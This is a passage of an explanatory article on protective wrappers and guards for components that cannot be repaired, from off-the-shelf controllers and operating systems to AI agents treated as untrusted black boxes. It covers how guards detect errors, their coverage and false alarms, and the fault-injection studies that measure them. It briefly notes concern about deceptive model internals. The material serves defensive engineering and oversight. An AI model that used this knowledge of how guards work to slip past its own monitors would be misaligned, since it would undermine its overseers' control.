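# External wrappers for components that cannot be repaired, from off-the-shelf software to AI agents

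## What does it mean to guard a component you cannot repair?

In safety engineering, a wrapper is a layer of hardware or software that sits between a component and its surroundings and can read, block or change what passes between them. Engineers use protective wrappers when a system depends on a component whose faults they cannot remove, usually because they bought it and have no access to its internals. The wrapper leaves the component unchanged and deals with the consequences of its errors. By 2001 researchers were working out how to build wrappers around off-the-shelf software. Some of them now recommend wrappers for AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools.

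### Why integrators use components they cannot repair

An off-the-shelf component is hardware or software that an organisation buys or reuses as it is and cannot change internally. The organisation that builds the component into a larger system is the integrator. A related term, software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP), covers software whose development record is missing or too thin to support a safety claim. The term comes from work for the UK Health and Safety Executive, summarised in *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)* by Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome. The paper's examples include graphics libraries, operating systems, compilers and the small industrial computers that run machinery.

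The usual reason for buying such software is cost, and sometimes no other way exists to finish the system in a practicable time. There is also a safety argument in its favour. When many customers use a product, they run into its faults and report them, and the developer corrects them. Bishop and colleagues give a lower bound for the effect. If a program has N faults at release and t years of accumulated use, its mean time to failure is at least

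e · t / (N · d)

where e is about 2.718 and d is the number of times the software fails from a fault before the developer fixes it. With ten faults, 1,000 years of accumulated use and a fix after each first failure, the bound is about 270 years. If each fault causes five failures before the fix arrives, it drops to about 54. New features bring new faults with little use behind them: five of these after one year of use pull the bound down to roughly six months, however good the record of the older code. So the reliability of a popular product may be high, but it rests on the vendor's diligence and release schedule, and the integrator controls neither.

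Integrators also cannot easily check off-the-shelf components. Popov, Riddle and colleagues (2001) list the difficulties in *On Systematic Design of Protectors for Employing OTS Items*: the components are not reliable enough, or there is too little evidence to tell; their specifications are incomplete or wrong; and integrators often use them in settings they were not designed for. Integrators can collect reports of known bugs, but they can seldom expect the vendor to fix a fault on request. Open-source components pose some of the same problems, even though integrators have access to the source code.

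### Why an AI agent resembles such a component

Most organisations that deploy an AI agent are in the integrator's position. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, all of which could act on a computer with limited supervision and make at least three tool calls in a row on their own. Almost all ran on models from three families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Twenty-three were fully closed products. The developers of the other seven had published the code of the surrounding framework, which is not the same as publishing the model. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, is a service that businesses use to assemble their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every use a customer will make of an agent, and the customer cannot inspect the model underneath.

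Even the vendor of an AI model, though, doesn't know it the way a programmer knows a conventional program. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, notes that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Whatever the model learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and any one behaviour depends on many of them. Current tools for reading the weights fall far short of explaining them fully.

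Repair is therefore uncertain. A developer who finds a bad behaviour can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of better behaviour, or edit its weights directly. Barez and colleagues point out that later training may suppress a behaviour while its cause remains unexplained. According to *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026), a repair that restores the right outputs may also change unrelated ones, and the location of a fault can be a weak guide to where an edit will work.

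Repair can succeed. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports attempts to correct agents' failures by changing the weights of models from five families. Fine-tuning on an overseer's corrections passed every test in nine of ten runs outside the Qwen family. It failed a retention test in all three Qwen runs, and when it failed it also disturbed an unrelated behaviour, making agents ask again for information they already had. Targeted editing, at the place where the researchers had located the problem, succeeded in all three Qwen runs but broke down in other families, in some by outright collapse. The paper maps these outcomes but offers no rule for predicting them, so repair is a weak basis for a safety claim. An integrator who reaches the model only through a vendor's interface cannot edit the weights at all.

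### Faults, errors and failures

People use "bug" to mean a mistake in a program, the wrong value that results, or the breakdown that follows. Dependability engineers distinguish these because a wrapper can act on only some of them. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error.

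Popov and colleagues use the example of a boiler. A bought-in controller card reads temperature and pressure from sensors, and switches a burner and valves to keep both within range. Suppose the card's program has a mistake in how it handles very fast rises in temperature. This mistake is the fault, and it can lie dormant for years. One day the temperature climbs quickly and the program computes a value that is far too low, which is the error. The controller fails when the card then sends "burner on" to a boiler that is already too hot.

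A component's failure is a fault in the larger system, and something may still stop that fault from doing damage. When a boiler's controller issues a bad command, for example, the boiler itself has not failed yet. A wrapper acts between the component's failure and the system's. It cannot correct the mistake in the program or the wrong value in memory, but it can intercept the command before it reaches the burner. It can also keep a nonsensical sensor reading from reaching the controller.

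### The terms for a guard and its performance

The *guard* is the part of a wrapper, or a separate system, that checks behaviour against a safety rule and can override that behaviour. For the boiler, the rule might be that no "burner on" command passes above a certain temperature. The integrator doesn't need to know the controller's program to write such a rule, but does need to write down what the controller and the boiler may do to each other. Popov and colleagues call this account the acceptable behaviour constraints.

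When the guard overrides the controller, it needs a *safe state* to put the system into. This is a condition the system can enter at any time without causing serious harm. A boiler is in a safe state when its burner is off, and a train normally is when it is at a standstill.

A guard's performance is measured by its coverage and its false alarms. *Coverage* is the probability that, once a dangerous error has occurred, the guard detects and handles it before it causes harm. A *false alarm* is an intervention when the component was behaving correctly. Increasing coverage tends to increase false alarms. If the engineer lowers the temperature limit, the guard will catch more dangerous commands but also interrupt more harmless ones. A guard that kept the burner off all day would have excellent coverage, but the burner would provide no heat.

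Engineers who assess protection systems often use the *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, which is the chance that a system fails when it is called on to act. A pfd of 0.001 means one failure in a thousand such calls, on average. If each dangerous error of the component counts as a demand on the guard, the guard's pfd is one minus its coverage.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after accounting for every protection. It is easy to underestimate because protections that look separate on a diagram may share a weakness. If the controller and the guard use the same temperature sensor and it sticks at a low reading, neither will detect that the boiler is overheating. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause defeats several protections at once. Popov and colleagues warn against a related assumption, that wrappers are simple and therefore trustworthy. A wrapper is software,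 as prone to defects as any other software of similar complexity. This is why engineers may want an *assured guard*, which is simple and well understood enough to verify by conventional methods, without relying on AI.

A *safety case* combines all this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bishop and colleagues give the example of DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises industry on handling explosive dusts. Its safety case had to support a probability of between one in a hundred and one in a thousand that a consultation would produce a dangerous result. The developers used several pieces of SOUP, including Microsoft Windows, a C++ compiler and a Prolog programming system. For each, the safety case lists the dangerous failures and the defences against them. Static analysis and statistical testing guarded against faulty code from the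 compiler. For Windows, the defence was that a user would notice if the screen froze.

### Three strategies against faults

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) distinguishes three strategies. The first is to avoid faults by designing carefully and by finding and correcting mistakes before the system goes into use. The second is to tolerate faults, which means accepting that some remain and trying to stop the resulting errors from turning into system failures. The third is to manage failure so that it does little harm, as when a train comes to a halt.

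Wrapping is a form of fault tolerance, which Avižienis and colleagues describe as detecting errors and then recovering from them. They also mention systems whose faults nobody can practically remove, such as the hardware of a deep-space probe. The buyer of a closed component is in much the same position, but for commercial reasons instead of distance. The line between tolerating a fault and managing a failure is not sharp. A guard that turns off the burner tolerates the controller's fault in that nothing explodes, but the building still loses its heating, and how much harm that does depends on who needed the heat.

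According to Bishop and colleagues, a system with a doubtful component needs no run-time defences, such as a wrapper, if evidence from testing, analysis or past use shows that the component's probability of failure is acceptably low. This is hard to show for AI models at present, because computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts this with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds.

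### From uncertain software to AI

Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same conclusion by considering fault avoidance. Classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for AI. They therefore look for protection outside the component, and describe this approach as "very similar" to the one engineers developed for off-the-shelf components and SOUP. Robin Bloomfield also co-wrote the study of SOUP for the Health and Safety Executive.

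The position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that engineers should treat AI components as "untrusted black boxes" and check or guard them from outside while they run. It contrasts "safe use of AI" with "safe AI", the attempt to make the model itself trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby think fine-tuning and careful instructions will always be imperfect, because a language model has a huge number of rare defects.

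Not everyone would accept this division of labour. Barez and colleagues describe a school of researchers who hold that only a full understanding of a model can rule out hidden failure modes or deceptive internal processes, and a wrapper doesn't provide that understanding. The objection is strong when a dangerous act looks harmless from outside, but it offers no alternative for systems already in use, because the same survey shows that tools for understanding models are still far from that goal. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correct behaviour is hard even to specify for a general-purpose agent, and that checking it will probably take more AI.

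Whether a wrapper is good enough also depends on the requirements for the whole system. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, and what is acceptable varies with the use. Daily errors are acceptable in an agent that drafts replies for a clerk to read, but not when the same agent, with identical weights, has authority to pay invoices.

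Whether it is acceptable to use a guarded AI agent therefore depends on the component, the guard and the setting. The component's dangerous errors must be detectable in some form at its interface, and rare enough that a good guard does not let too many through. The guard must recognise those errors in time and not share the component's blind spots. The setting must offer a safe state, or at least an action that someone can still undo. The boiler met all of these conditions, largely because its designers had a thermometer, a known danger and a burner they could turn off.

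## How can a wrapper tell that a black box is going wrong?

A wrapper around a closed component can only read the messages that pass in and out. To detect a problem, it has to compare those messages with a description of what they should look like, which the integrator usually has to write without a reliable specification. Researchers at City University, London, and the University of Newcastle upon Tyne studied how to do this in a joint project, Diversity with Off-The-Shelf Components, from November 2000 to April 2004. The Centre for Software Reliability's project summary, *DOTS* (2004), describes wrappers as a form of software fault tolerance that researchers had not yet studied as such.

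### Writing the acceptable behaviour constraints

The acceptable behaviour constraints cover traffic in both directions, because Popov and colleagues design the wrapper to protect the bought-in component and the rest of the system from each other.

If the vendor's specification were complete and correct, the integrator could simply turn it into checks. It seldom is, so Popov and colleagues draw on five sources of information:

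- the vendor's description of the component;
- the integrator's own description of what the component has to do in this system, which is usually less than the vendor offers;
- what the integrator expects the component to do in practice, including failures on inputs that the vendor permits;
- behaviour that would be especially unacceptable, whether or not anyone knows how likely it is;
- the specification of the rest of the system.

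These descriptions overlap, and each is incomplete. The fourth requires no knowledge of the component, so it is valuable when the integrator knows very little about it. An example is the rule against sending "burner on" to a hot boiler.

The integrator finds the gaps between the descriptions by comparing what each side needs with what the other supplies. Let R be the set of properties that the rest of the system requires from the component, and P the set the component provides. These properties include timing and accuracy, which often differ between products that appear to do the same job. If R contains something missing from P, the component is unsuitable. The difference P − R contains everything the component does that the system does not require. Popov and colleagues call this "unrequired functionality" and treat a bug as one kind of it.

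The integrator then goes through the properties one at a time, much as chemical engineers do in a hazard and operability study, where a team asks what would happen if each quantity in a plant departed from its intended value. For each property, the integrator asks what happens if the component fails to provide it, whether there is evidence that the component can provide it, and whether that evidence applies in this setting. If the component has a function that the system doesn't need, the integrator asks whether anyone can predict what that function will do. Where an answer reveals a threat, the integrator records the protection against it and how much confidence that protection deserves. When the vendor releases a new version, the integrator can use this record to check whether the wrapper's assumptions still hold.

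*A Dependable Architecture for COTS-Based Software Systems using Protective Wrappers* (de C. Guerra, Rubira and colleagues, 2004) gives the practical steps. The integrator collects the vendor's interface documents and list of known bugs, then tests the component on the kind of work it will do in the finished system. The integrator records which functions and input ranges the tests covered, where the component departed from its documentation, and any potentially dangerous conditions in the functions that the tests never reached. The integrator then uses this record to write the constraints as checks that a program can run. A check may concern a single value, the sequence of messages so far, or any internal state that the wrapper can read without altering it. De C. Guerra and colleagues consider the testing unavoidable and the hardest part of developing a wrapper.

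*Protective Wrapping of Off-the-Shelf Components* (van der Meulen, Riddle and colleagues, 2005) shows how to write a constraint around a gap that remains in a component's documentation. Suppose the controller's manual is unclear about what happens when a pressure or temperature reading is negative. The prudent assumption is that the controller could then do anything. Let p be the pressure that the sensor reports and p′ the pressure that the wrapper passes to the controller. The integrator can rely on the controller only if p′ ≥ 0, so whenever p is negative, the wrapper sends p′ = 0. Because the controller is then working from a made-up reading, its command to the burner cannot be trusted either. The wrapper therefore replaces that command with zero, which turns the burner off. With the same two rules for temperature, the integrator does not need to know how the controller handles negative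 readings.

The fewer assumptions an integrator makes about a component, the more kinds of strange behaviour the wrapper and the rest of the system must handle. According to van der Meulen and colleagues, this extra burden is easier to accept when the strange behaviour is more likely to occur.

### The cues

Fault-tolerant systems normally trigger a defence when they detect an error. With a closed component, designers often cannot detect an error early or be sure that it is one. Popov and colleagues therefore let the wrapper also react to suspicious situations, where the designer lacks sufficient evidence that the system is behaving correctly and will continue to do so. A cue can be a sign of an error or of a suspicious situation. The table below condenses their checklist, mostly with their boiler examples.

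| Cue | Example in the boiler | What the integrator must know about |
|---|---|---|
| Input outside the range that the system's designers planned for | Temperature and pressure beyond the expected limits | The design of the whole system |
| Input outside the range in which the component has earned trust | Temperature changing faster than in any test | The component's test record |
| Input with a record of causing trouble | Readings near the edge of the controller's permitted range, where other users report problems | Bug reports and users' experience |
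| Illegal input | A message with a syntax error | The rules of the interface |
| Input that is wrong given what came before | Sensor readings that suddenly arrive faster than the specified rate | The specification of the rest of the system |
| Illegal or detectably wrong output | "Burner off" when the temperature is low and falling | What the component is supposed to do |
| Output that is risky for the rest of the system | Commands that arrive faster than the receiving equipment can take them | The limits of the rest of the system |
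| Sign that the component has used a function the integrator does not trust | A reply that only an untested function produces | The component's functions and test record |

An input outside the tested range is not evidence that anything has gone wrong. The controller may handle a very fast rise in temperature well, but no test has shown that it does. By contrast, the cue for inputs that have caused trouble is based on problems other people have had. Popov and colleagues mention researchers who found such inputs deliberately by injecting faults into operating systems, then wrote wrappers to intercept the calls that caused errors.

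An illegal output is much stronger evidence, because the component has broken a rule it was supposed to follow. To check for a risky output, the integrator compares the command with what the boiler can withstand, regardless of whether the controller computed the command as its programmer intended. This is useful when the specification is poor, since integrators generally know the boiler better than they know the controller.

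How strongly a cue indicates an error is separate from how dangerous the situation is. A controller that turns the burner off while the boiler is cold and getting colder has clearly made a mistake, but the immediate effect is only that the boiler stays cold. A temperature rise at an untested rate may involve no mistake, yet it could come just before an accident. Van der Meulen and colleagues therefore accept reactions to behaviour that may turn out to be correct, particularly when the suspected failure would have severe consequences.

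### The steam-boiler experiment

The Newcastle researchers tried the method on a simulated industrial boiler. *Protective Wrapper Development* (Anderson, Feng and colleagues, 2002) presented the first version, and *Error Recovery for a Boiler System with OTS PID Controller* (Anderson, Feng and colleagues, 2003) added a systematic way of recovering from errors. *Wrapping the Future* (Anderson, Randell and Romanovsky, 2004), an overview, describes the rules most fully.

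Experiments on a real critical system would have been dangerous, so the team adapted a model from Honeywell, a maker of industrial control equipment. It was written in Simulink, a program for simulating physical systems, and represented a coal-fired boiler that produces steam on demand. Sensors measured quantities such as steam pressure, steam flow and the amount of water in the boiler's drum. Actuators adjusted the supply of water, coal and air. Operators set the coal quality and steam load in advance.

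The off-the-shelf component was a PID controller, a very common device for holding a quantity at a target. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms it adds together. If e is the gap between the target and the measured value, the controller's command is

K₁ · e + K₂ · (the sum of e over time) + K₃ · (the rate of change of e)

where K₁, K₂ and K₃ are constants that engineers tune for each plant. The second term gives the controller a memory, so the same reading can properly lead to different commands at different times. A wrapper that sees only the current reading cannot work out what the right command would be.

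Anderson and colleagues chose to treat the controller as a black box. They also had no full external specification of it and only limited information about the boiler, which they thought made the exercise more realistic. From this they wrote an approximate specification, a set of acceptable behaviour constraints. The wrapper repeatedly checked the controller's inputs and outputs for missing, invalid or unacceptable values, and also checked the inputs for marginal or suspect ones.

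The team sorted the resulting cues into three categories of error: a signal could be unavailable, violate a constraint (usually by going out of range), or oscillate too widely or too rapidly. None of these checks requires the correct value of a command, because they detect signals that no healthy system should produce.

For each error the wrapper had one of three responses:

- **Substitute.** Reset the signal to a normal value and alert the operator.
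- **Wait and escalate.** Wait for a set time, and do nothing if the error disappears. If it persists, sound an alarm and wait again. If it still persists, shut the system down.
- **Shut down.** Stop the boiler at once and send an alarm.

The wrapper's designer chooses the two waiting times. The wrapper's response depended on where the error appeared and how dangerous it was. Anderson and colleagues singled out two measurements, steam pressure and drum level. Steam pressure can cause an explosion if it rises too high. The drum level indicates the mass of water in the boiler. Too little water exposes the tubes to heat stress, and too much can spill over and cause corrosion. The full rule was as follows.

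| Where the error appears | Signal missing or out of range | Signal oscillating |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's commands | Substitute | Substitute |
| Configuration settings | Substitute | Substitute |
| Drum level and steam pressure readings | Shut down | Wait and escalate |
| Other readings sent to the controller | Wait and escalate | Wait and escalate |

Errors in the controller's own commands led to the mildest response, even though the wrapper was there to guard against them. This is probably because a wrapper between the controller and the actuators can replace a bad command before it takes effect, but it has no substitute for a lost steam pressure reading. Without that reading, neither the controller nor the wrapper can detect how close the boiler is to bursting, and stopping is the only safe choice. Replacing a command can also fail, since a command that is normal on most days may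 be wrong for the boiler's present state. Anderson and colleagues add that any real plant would need a safety analysis before adopting this strategy or another one.

### Results with injected faults

To test the wrapper, the researchers injected two groups of faults. The first group corrupted the signals between the controller and the rest of the system with a constant bias, random noise, a value stuck at its previous reading, or a value stuck at a random one. The second group disturbed the controller's algorithm by briefly setting values to zero or overwriting its control parameters. The slides for *Wrapping the Future* (Anderson, Randell and Romanovsky, 2004) show one failure in which the process dies while important variables keep rising or falling dangerously.

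A preliminary examination of the data indicated that the wrapper had been "very effective" in reducing serious failures of the boiler. Anderson and colleagues give no figure for this reduction, for the share of injected faults that the wrapper caught, or for how often it intervened unnecessarily. The experiment was partly meant to test whether a team with little information about a controller could write constraints that did some good. The result shows that it could, but doesn't provide a coverage figure that an engineer could put into a safety case. The faults were also artificial, and nobody knows how closely they resemble those in a real controller. Some seem easier to detect than others. For example, heavy noise shows up as oscillation, but a reading stuck at a plausible value would pass checks for missing, out-of-range or unstable readings.

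De C. Guerra and colleagues rebuilt the same case with a different software architecture and published the constraints in detail. They divided the control task among three PID controllers, for water, coal and air, each with its own wrapper. The air-flow controller's wrapper required the oxygen target to be between 0 and 0.1, the coal feed rate between 0 and 1, and the outgoing air-flow command between 0 and 0.1. It also required the coal feed rate and the air-flow command to settle before they reached a maximum number of oscillations, and replies to arrive within a time limit. Its eight constraints and error handler took about a hundred lines of code.

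The wrapper passed upwards any problem it could not solve. If the air-flow controller failed to reply in time, the wrapper's detector reported a timeout to the local error handler. That handler had no remedy, so it reported "no response" to the handler for the whole boiler, which then shut the system down.

De C. Guerra and colleagues injected various faults into the simulation and reported that the system passed all tests. To pass, it had to abort the faulty operation and then either stop the boiler or raise an alarm, as specified. A wrapper can pass such tests and still interrupt the steam supply too often, and the paper gives no rate of unnecessary stops. The design also assumes that the sensors, the actuators and the connections between components do not fail, although in a real boiler they sometimes do.

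De C. Guerra and colleagues expect that the approach may not work well for operating systems and other infrastructure, or for software that interacts intensively with people, such as word processors. Many AI agents belong to the second group. The designer has to anticipate how the component will behave in a particular system, which is much easier when the input is a handful of numbers than when it is whatever a person decides to type.

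### Other ways to respond

The boiler experiment used three of many possible responses. A system can recover by returning to an earlier correct state or by moving forward to a new acceptable one. Anderson and colleagues chose forward recovery because off-the-shelf components rarely provide a way to return to an earlier state. Where a component does have an "undo" function, van der Meulen and colleagues suggest that the wrapper could use it and then try again. A wrapper could also store the messages it has sent, reset the component, and replay them with slight changes, which might avoid triggering the same fault.

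A wrapper may need to choose substitute values carefully. If a sensor briefly reports a negative pressure, sending zero keeps the controller's input within its documented range but also creates a sudden drop, which the third term of the PID formula reacts to. Van der Meulen and colleagues therefore mention the alternative of repeating the previous value, which makes the step smaller. This protects well against a momentary spike of noise, but if the sensor has failed, the wrapper will keep repeating an increasingly outdated reading.

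The wrapper can also let a suspicious message through and check what follows more strictly. Or it can redirect the work to what Popov and colleagues describe as a trusted but less sophisticated version of the component's functions. De C. Guerra and colleagues cite the Simplex framework of the 1990s, which paired an off-the-shelf component with a specially written unit whose algorithms were so simple that its designers assumed it had no bugs. A boiler with such a fallback may be able to keep producing steam, at lower efficiency, while its main controller is out of action.

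Resetting the component often clears a temporary error, but it also erases the component's memory, including the running sum in a PID controller. Van der Meulen and colleagues consider this acceptable in a control system if the designer can show that the controller will read its inputs and return to a correct state quickly enough. The lost history may matter more in other systems. For example, a program that loses its record of issuing a payment could issue it again.

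Any of these measures may fail if the fault is permanent or keeps coming back, so the wrapper should then escalate. After a reset, for instance, it can start a timer and shut down the boiler if normal control has not resumed when the time runs out. Once it has found one problem, it can also react to cues that it would otherwise have ignored. Popov and colleagues propose keeping a log so that the wrapper can take earlier events into account when it evaluates a later cue.

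### Keeping the wrapper simple

Each of these refinements adds code, and a mistake in that code can cause a failure. A faulty wrapper might receive a correct value but pass on a wrong one, or ignore a cue it should act on. Anderson and colleagues advise keeping wrappers as simple as possible. They also recommend a rigorous development process in which the constraints serve as a formal contract for the interface. Popov and colleagues note that designers may rule out some complicated responses from the start to avoid getting them wrong.

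Van der Meulen and colleagues think that bugs will be a negligible risk in many wrappers, because the wrappers are small and easy to verify. Most wrapper failures will come from the limits of the checks that a designer can feasibly write. Even a wrapper with no bugs will let through a wrong value that looks reasonable, and it will stop the boiler for a harmless reading that crosses a limit. The risk from bugs grows as wrappers become more elaborate, and at some point added sophistication does more harm than good. Nobody has a formula for finding that point, but its exact location matters less if designers bias the wrapper towards failures with known, mild consequences, such as turning off the burner rather than sending arbitrary numbers to the valves.

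One way to limit complexity is to build a stateless wrapper, which checks each message without storing anything about earlier ones. Such a wrapper is easier to verify because its behaviour does not depend on history. But it could not have done everything the boiler experiment required. Detecting an oscillation requires comparing a signal with its earlier values, and waiting to see whether an error disappears requires a record of when it began. A stateless wrapper therefore rules out cues that depend on history, along with the gentler responses. This might be a reasonable trade-off for a boiler with good pressure and water-level sensors, since the simplest checks already cover the worst dangers.

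### Missed failures and false alarms

Even if a wrapper has no bugs, its designer must decide how many cues it should react to. When a wrapper intervenes, it usually replaces a possible uncontrolled failure with a controlled loss of service. Each added cue increases coverage but also causes more false alarms. Van der Meulen and colleagues point out that the designer usually doesn't know how often uncontrolled failures or false alarms will occur.

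A simple calculation makes the difficulty clearer. Let q be the share of a cue's occurrences that would lead to a serious accident if the wrapper did nothing. Let H be the cost of the accident and C the cost of an intervention, and assume that the intervention always works. Ignoring the cue then costs q · H on average each time it appears, and acting on it costs C. Acting is worthwhile if

q > C / H

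If a shutdown costs £10,000 and an accident costs £1 million, the wrapper should shut the component down at any warning sign that is correct more than one time in a hundred. This is why engineers accept that a large majority of alarms will be false when an accident would be severe and a shutdown is cheap.

The engineer can estimate C and H at least roughly, but q is harder to estimate because it depends on how often the component makes dangerous errors as well as on the quality of the check. Suppose a check catches 90% of dangerous errors and produces one false alarm in every 1,000 hours of operation. If the component makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, about 8% of the alarms will be real, and the check is well worth having. With a better component that makes such an error once in a million hours, fewer than one in a thousand alarms from the same check will be real, and the check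 will do more harm than good.

An integrator who has bought a closed component of unknown reliability will struggle to tell these two cases apart. Van der Meulen and colleagues point out that designers cannot judge in advance which occurrences of a cue will be false alarms, so they cannot know whether reacting to it improves dependability overall. They except failures that are frequent and well understood, where the benefit is easy to predict. They also consider it reasonable to guard against foreseeable failures that could be severe and are cheap to prevent. In other cases the gain is uncertain, particularly when the system is already fairly dependable without a wrapper.

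*On the effectiveness of run-time checks* (van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla, 2005) tested checks on program outputs using thousands of programming contest entries, which were written to the same specifications and contained real faults. The checks were most effective for unreliable programs. For more reliable programs, they brought relatively little benefit compared with more expensive measures, especially running several independently written versions. The paper also explains that a designer can seldom predict how effective a check will be, because that depends on the unknown faults in the particular program.

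The boiler researchers had a method for choosing cues and responses, but they too lacked figures from which another engineer could estimate what a given set of cues would achieve. In their 2005 paper on protective wrapping, van der Meulen and colleagues call for experiments that measure error coverage, false-alarm rates and the resulting dependability for different classes of wrappers and components.

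## How many failures have wrappers caught in experiments?

Researchers had measured parts of coverage before van der Meulen and colleagues called for more experiments. Most of this work concerned operating systems, which many products depend on and few integrators can change. The researchers deliberately corrupted data or function calls and recorded what happened, with or without a wrapper in place. The results vary enormously. In one experiment, the same 31 wrappers caught every error from one group of faults but prevented almost no failures from two other groups.

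### The three parts of coverage

A wrapper handles a dangerous error only if it detects the error, detects it early enough to act, and then takes an action that works. Coverage is therefore a product of three probabilities:

coverage = D · T · R

D is the probability that the wrapper detects the error. T is the probability that a detected error leaves enough time to respond, and R is the probability that a timely response prevents the harm.

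Suppose D is 0.99, T is 0.98 and R is 0.5. Coverage is then about 0.485, so more than half of dangerous errors still cause harm, although the wrapper detects nearly all of them. Perfect detection would raise coverage only to 0.49, while raising R to 0.9 would bring it to 0.87. Coverage can never be higher than the lowest of the three numbers, so improving the detector achieves little if recovery is the weak part.

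A recovery rate of one half is plausible. *Software fault tolerance in computer operating systems* analyses how three operating systems, including IBM's mainframe system MVS, handled errors. MVS's built-in recovery routines almost doubled its fault tolerance, but the chance of a system failure was still almost 50% when critical system jobs were involved. IBM's programmers could see and change the inside of MVS, which a wrapper's designer usually cannot do with the wrapped component.

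Popov and colleagues note that off-the-shelf components are very often in an unknown, inconsistent state when they signal an error. A wrapper around a closed component may therefore receive a clear error message and still be unable to determine what state it has to recover from.

### How fault injection works

Waiting for natural failures would take too long. If a component makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, collecting a hundred such errors would take about a million hours of operation. Researchers therefore use fault injection. *Inoculating Software For Survivability*, an article on testing software under abnormal conditions, describes this as corrupting a program's data while it runs and then determining the effect.

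The experimenter first chooses what to corrupt and how. A common choice is a bit flip, which changes a single 0 in memory to a 1 or the reverse. Others are to call a function with an invalid value or to suppress an event that should have happened. The system then carries out some ordinary task, known as the workload, while the experimenter introduces one fault and records the outcome. After many runs, the experimenter repeats the series with the wrapper in place. If f₀ is the share of runs that end in failure without the wrapper and f₁ the share with it, then

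estimated coverage = 1 − f₁ / f₀

This works only if both series use the same mix of faults. It includes T and R only if the wrapper takes its real running time and attempts a real recovery during the experiment.

An experimenter cannot place a fault inside a closed component. Chen and May instead alter the values at the component's interface to imitate what an internal fault might produce (*New Design Techniques for Enhancing Fault Tolerant COTS Software Wrappers*, 2007). In principle, they would have to imitate every kind of anomaly the hidden code could generate.

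### What operating systems do with bad inputs

Ballista, a testing system used at Carnegie Mellon University, calls a component's functions with unusual or invalid values. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) explains that testers do not have to write a special program for each function. The results are highly repeatable, so a tester can isolate a single failing call and use it in a bug report or to build a wrapper.

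The largest set of published figures comes from *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems* (Koopman and DeVale, 2000). Koopman and DeVale tested 15 widely used operating systems, calling up to 233 functions on each from POSIX, a standard that defines the functions an operating system offers to programs. Depending on the system, 55% to 76% of the tests with exceptional values produced an error code, which is the correct response. Another 18% to 33% caused the function to terminate abnormally, and about 6% to 19% gave no sign of error. Five of the systems crashed completely after a single call.

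Ballista did not test a wrapper here, but its results show how many cases one would have to handle, since between 24% and 45% of the tests did not produce an error code. A wrapper that runs on the same machine stops when the whole machine crashes, so it has to recognise the dangerous call and block it beforehand. This looks feasible for many calls, because the most common causes were illegal pointers (memory addresses that the program may not use), numbers too large for the space reserved for them, and attempts to read past the end of a file. A few lines of code can check for some of these.

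Ballista used inputs selected to cause trouble, so these percentages are not failure rates in normal use. They are also not unique to one family of systems. Shelton, Koopman and Devale (2000), in *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API*, ran more than two million such tests on 237 functions in six versions of Windows, and similar tests on Linux.

### Blocking bad calls and converting exceptions

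HEALERS, a toolkit by Fetzer and Xiao, wraps C libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions for C programs. Van der Meulen and colleagues say it aims to protect these libraries automatically against parameter values that make them fail, whether accidental or malicious. Such a wrapper has to know which values are dangerous, but it doesn't need to know how the function works internally. It can't catch failures in which the function receives acceptable values and still returns a wrong result, because it checks only the parameters.

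The Windows NT wrappers of Ghosh, Schmid and Hill (1999) instead protected applications from the operating system. Windows sometimes reports a problem by raising an exception, which interrupts the program and may crash it if it has no code to handle the exception. *Inoculating Software For Survivability* cites the USS Yorktown, an American missile cruiser whose propulsion software reportedly crashed after an exception from Windows NT. A tug had to bring the ship back to port.

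According to the same article, a wrapper can prevent such a crash without access to the application's source code. Every Windows program contains a table with the addresses of the system functions it uses. An engineer changes the table so that each call goes to the wrapper first. The wrapper passes the call on, catches any exception that comes back, and gives the application an ordinary error code instead. This helps because many programmers neglect exceptions but almost always check for error codes.

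The engineer can test this remedy before the system goes into use by deliberately making a function return the error code and checking whether the application keeps running. For that one error, the test gives direct evidence about R. However, the article doesn't report failure counts with and without the wrappers, and it uses a limited standard of robustness, which requires only that an application not hang, crash or disrupt the system. An application that receives the code for "file not available" may meet this standard by carrying on without the file, even if the file contained the settings for a ship's engines.

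This wrapper needs a list of the exceptions each function can raise, taken from the function's documentation or from tests. It cannot help when the application also mishandles the error code, or when Windows returns wrong data without raising an exception.

### The microkernel experiments

The most detailed measurements come from LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. Its researchers studied microkernels, the small cores of operating systems that schedule tasks and keep them from interfering with each other. In *Dependability of COTS microkernel-based systems*, Arlat, Fabre and colleagues (2002) noted that developers of critical systems had no objective data on how commercial microkernels behave when faults occur. They built a fault injection environment called MAFALDA to provide it.

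In the same year, Rodríguez, Fabre and Arlat tested 31 wrappers on Chorus, a commercial microkernel (*Wrapping Real-time Systems from Temporal Logic Specifications*). The workload was a mine control program that pumped out water and monitored the air. It had to keep the pump off when methane was high, because the pump could set off an explosion.

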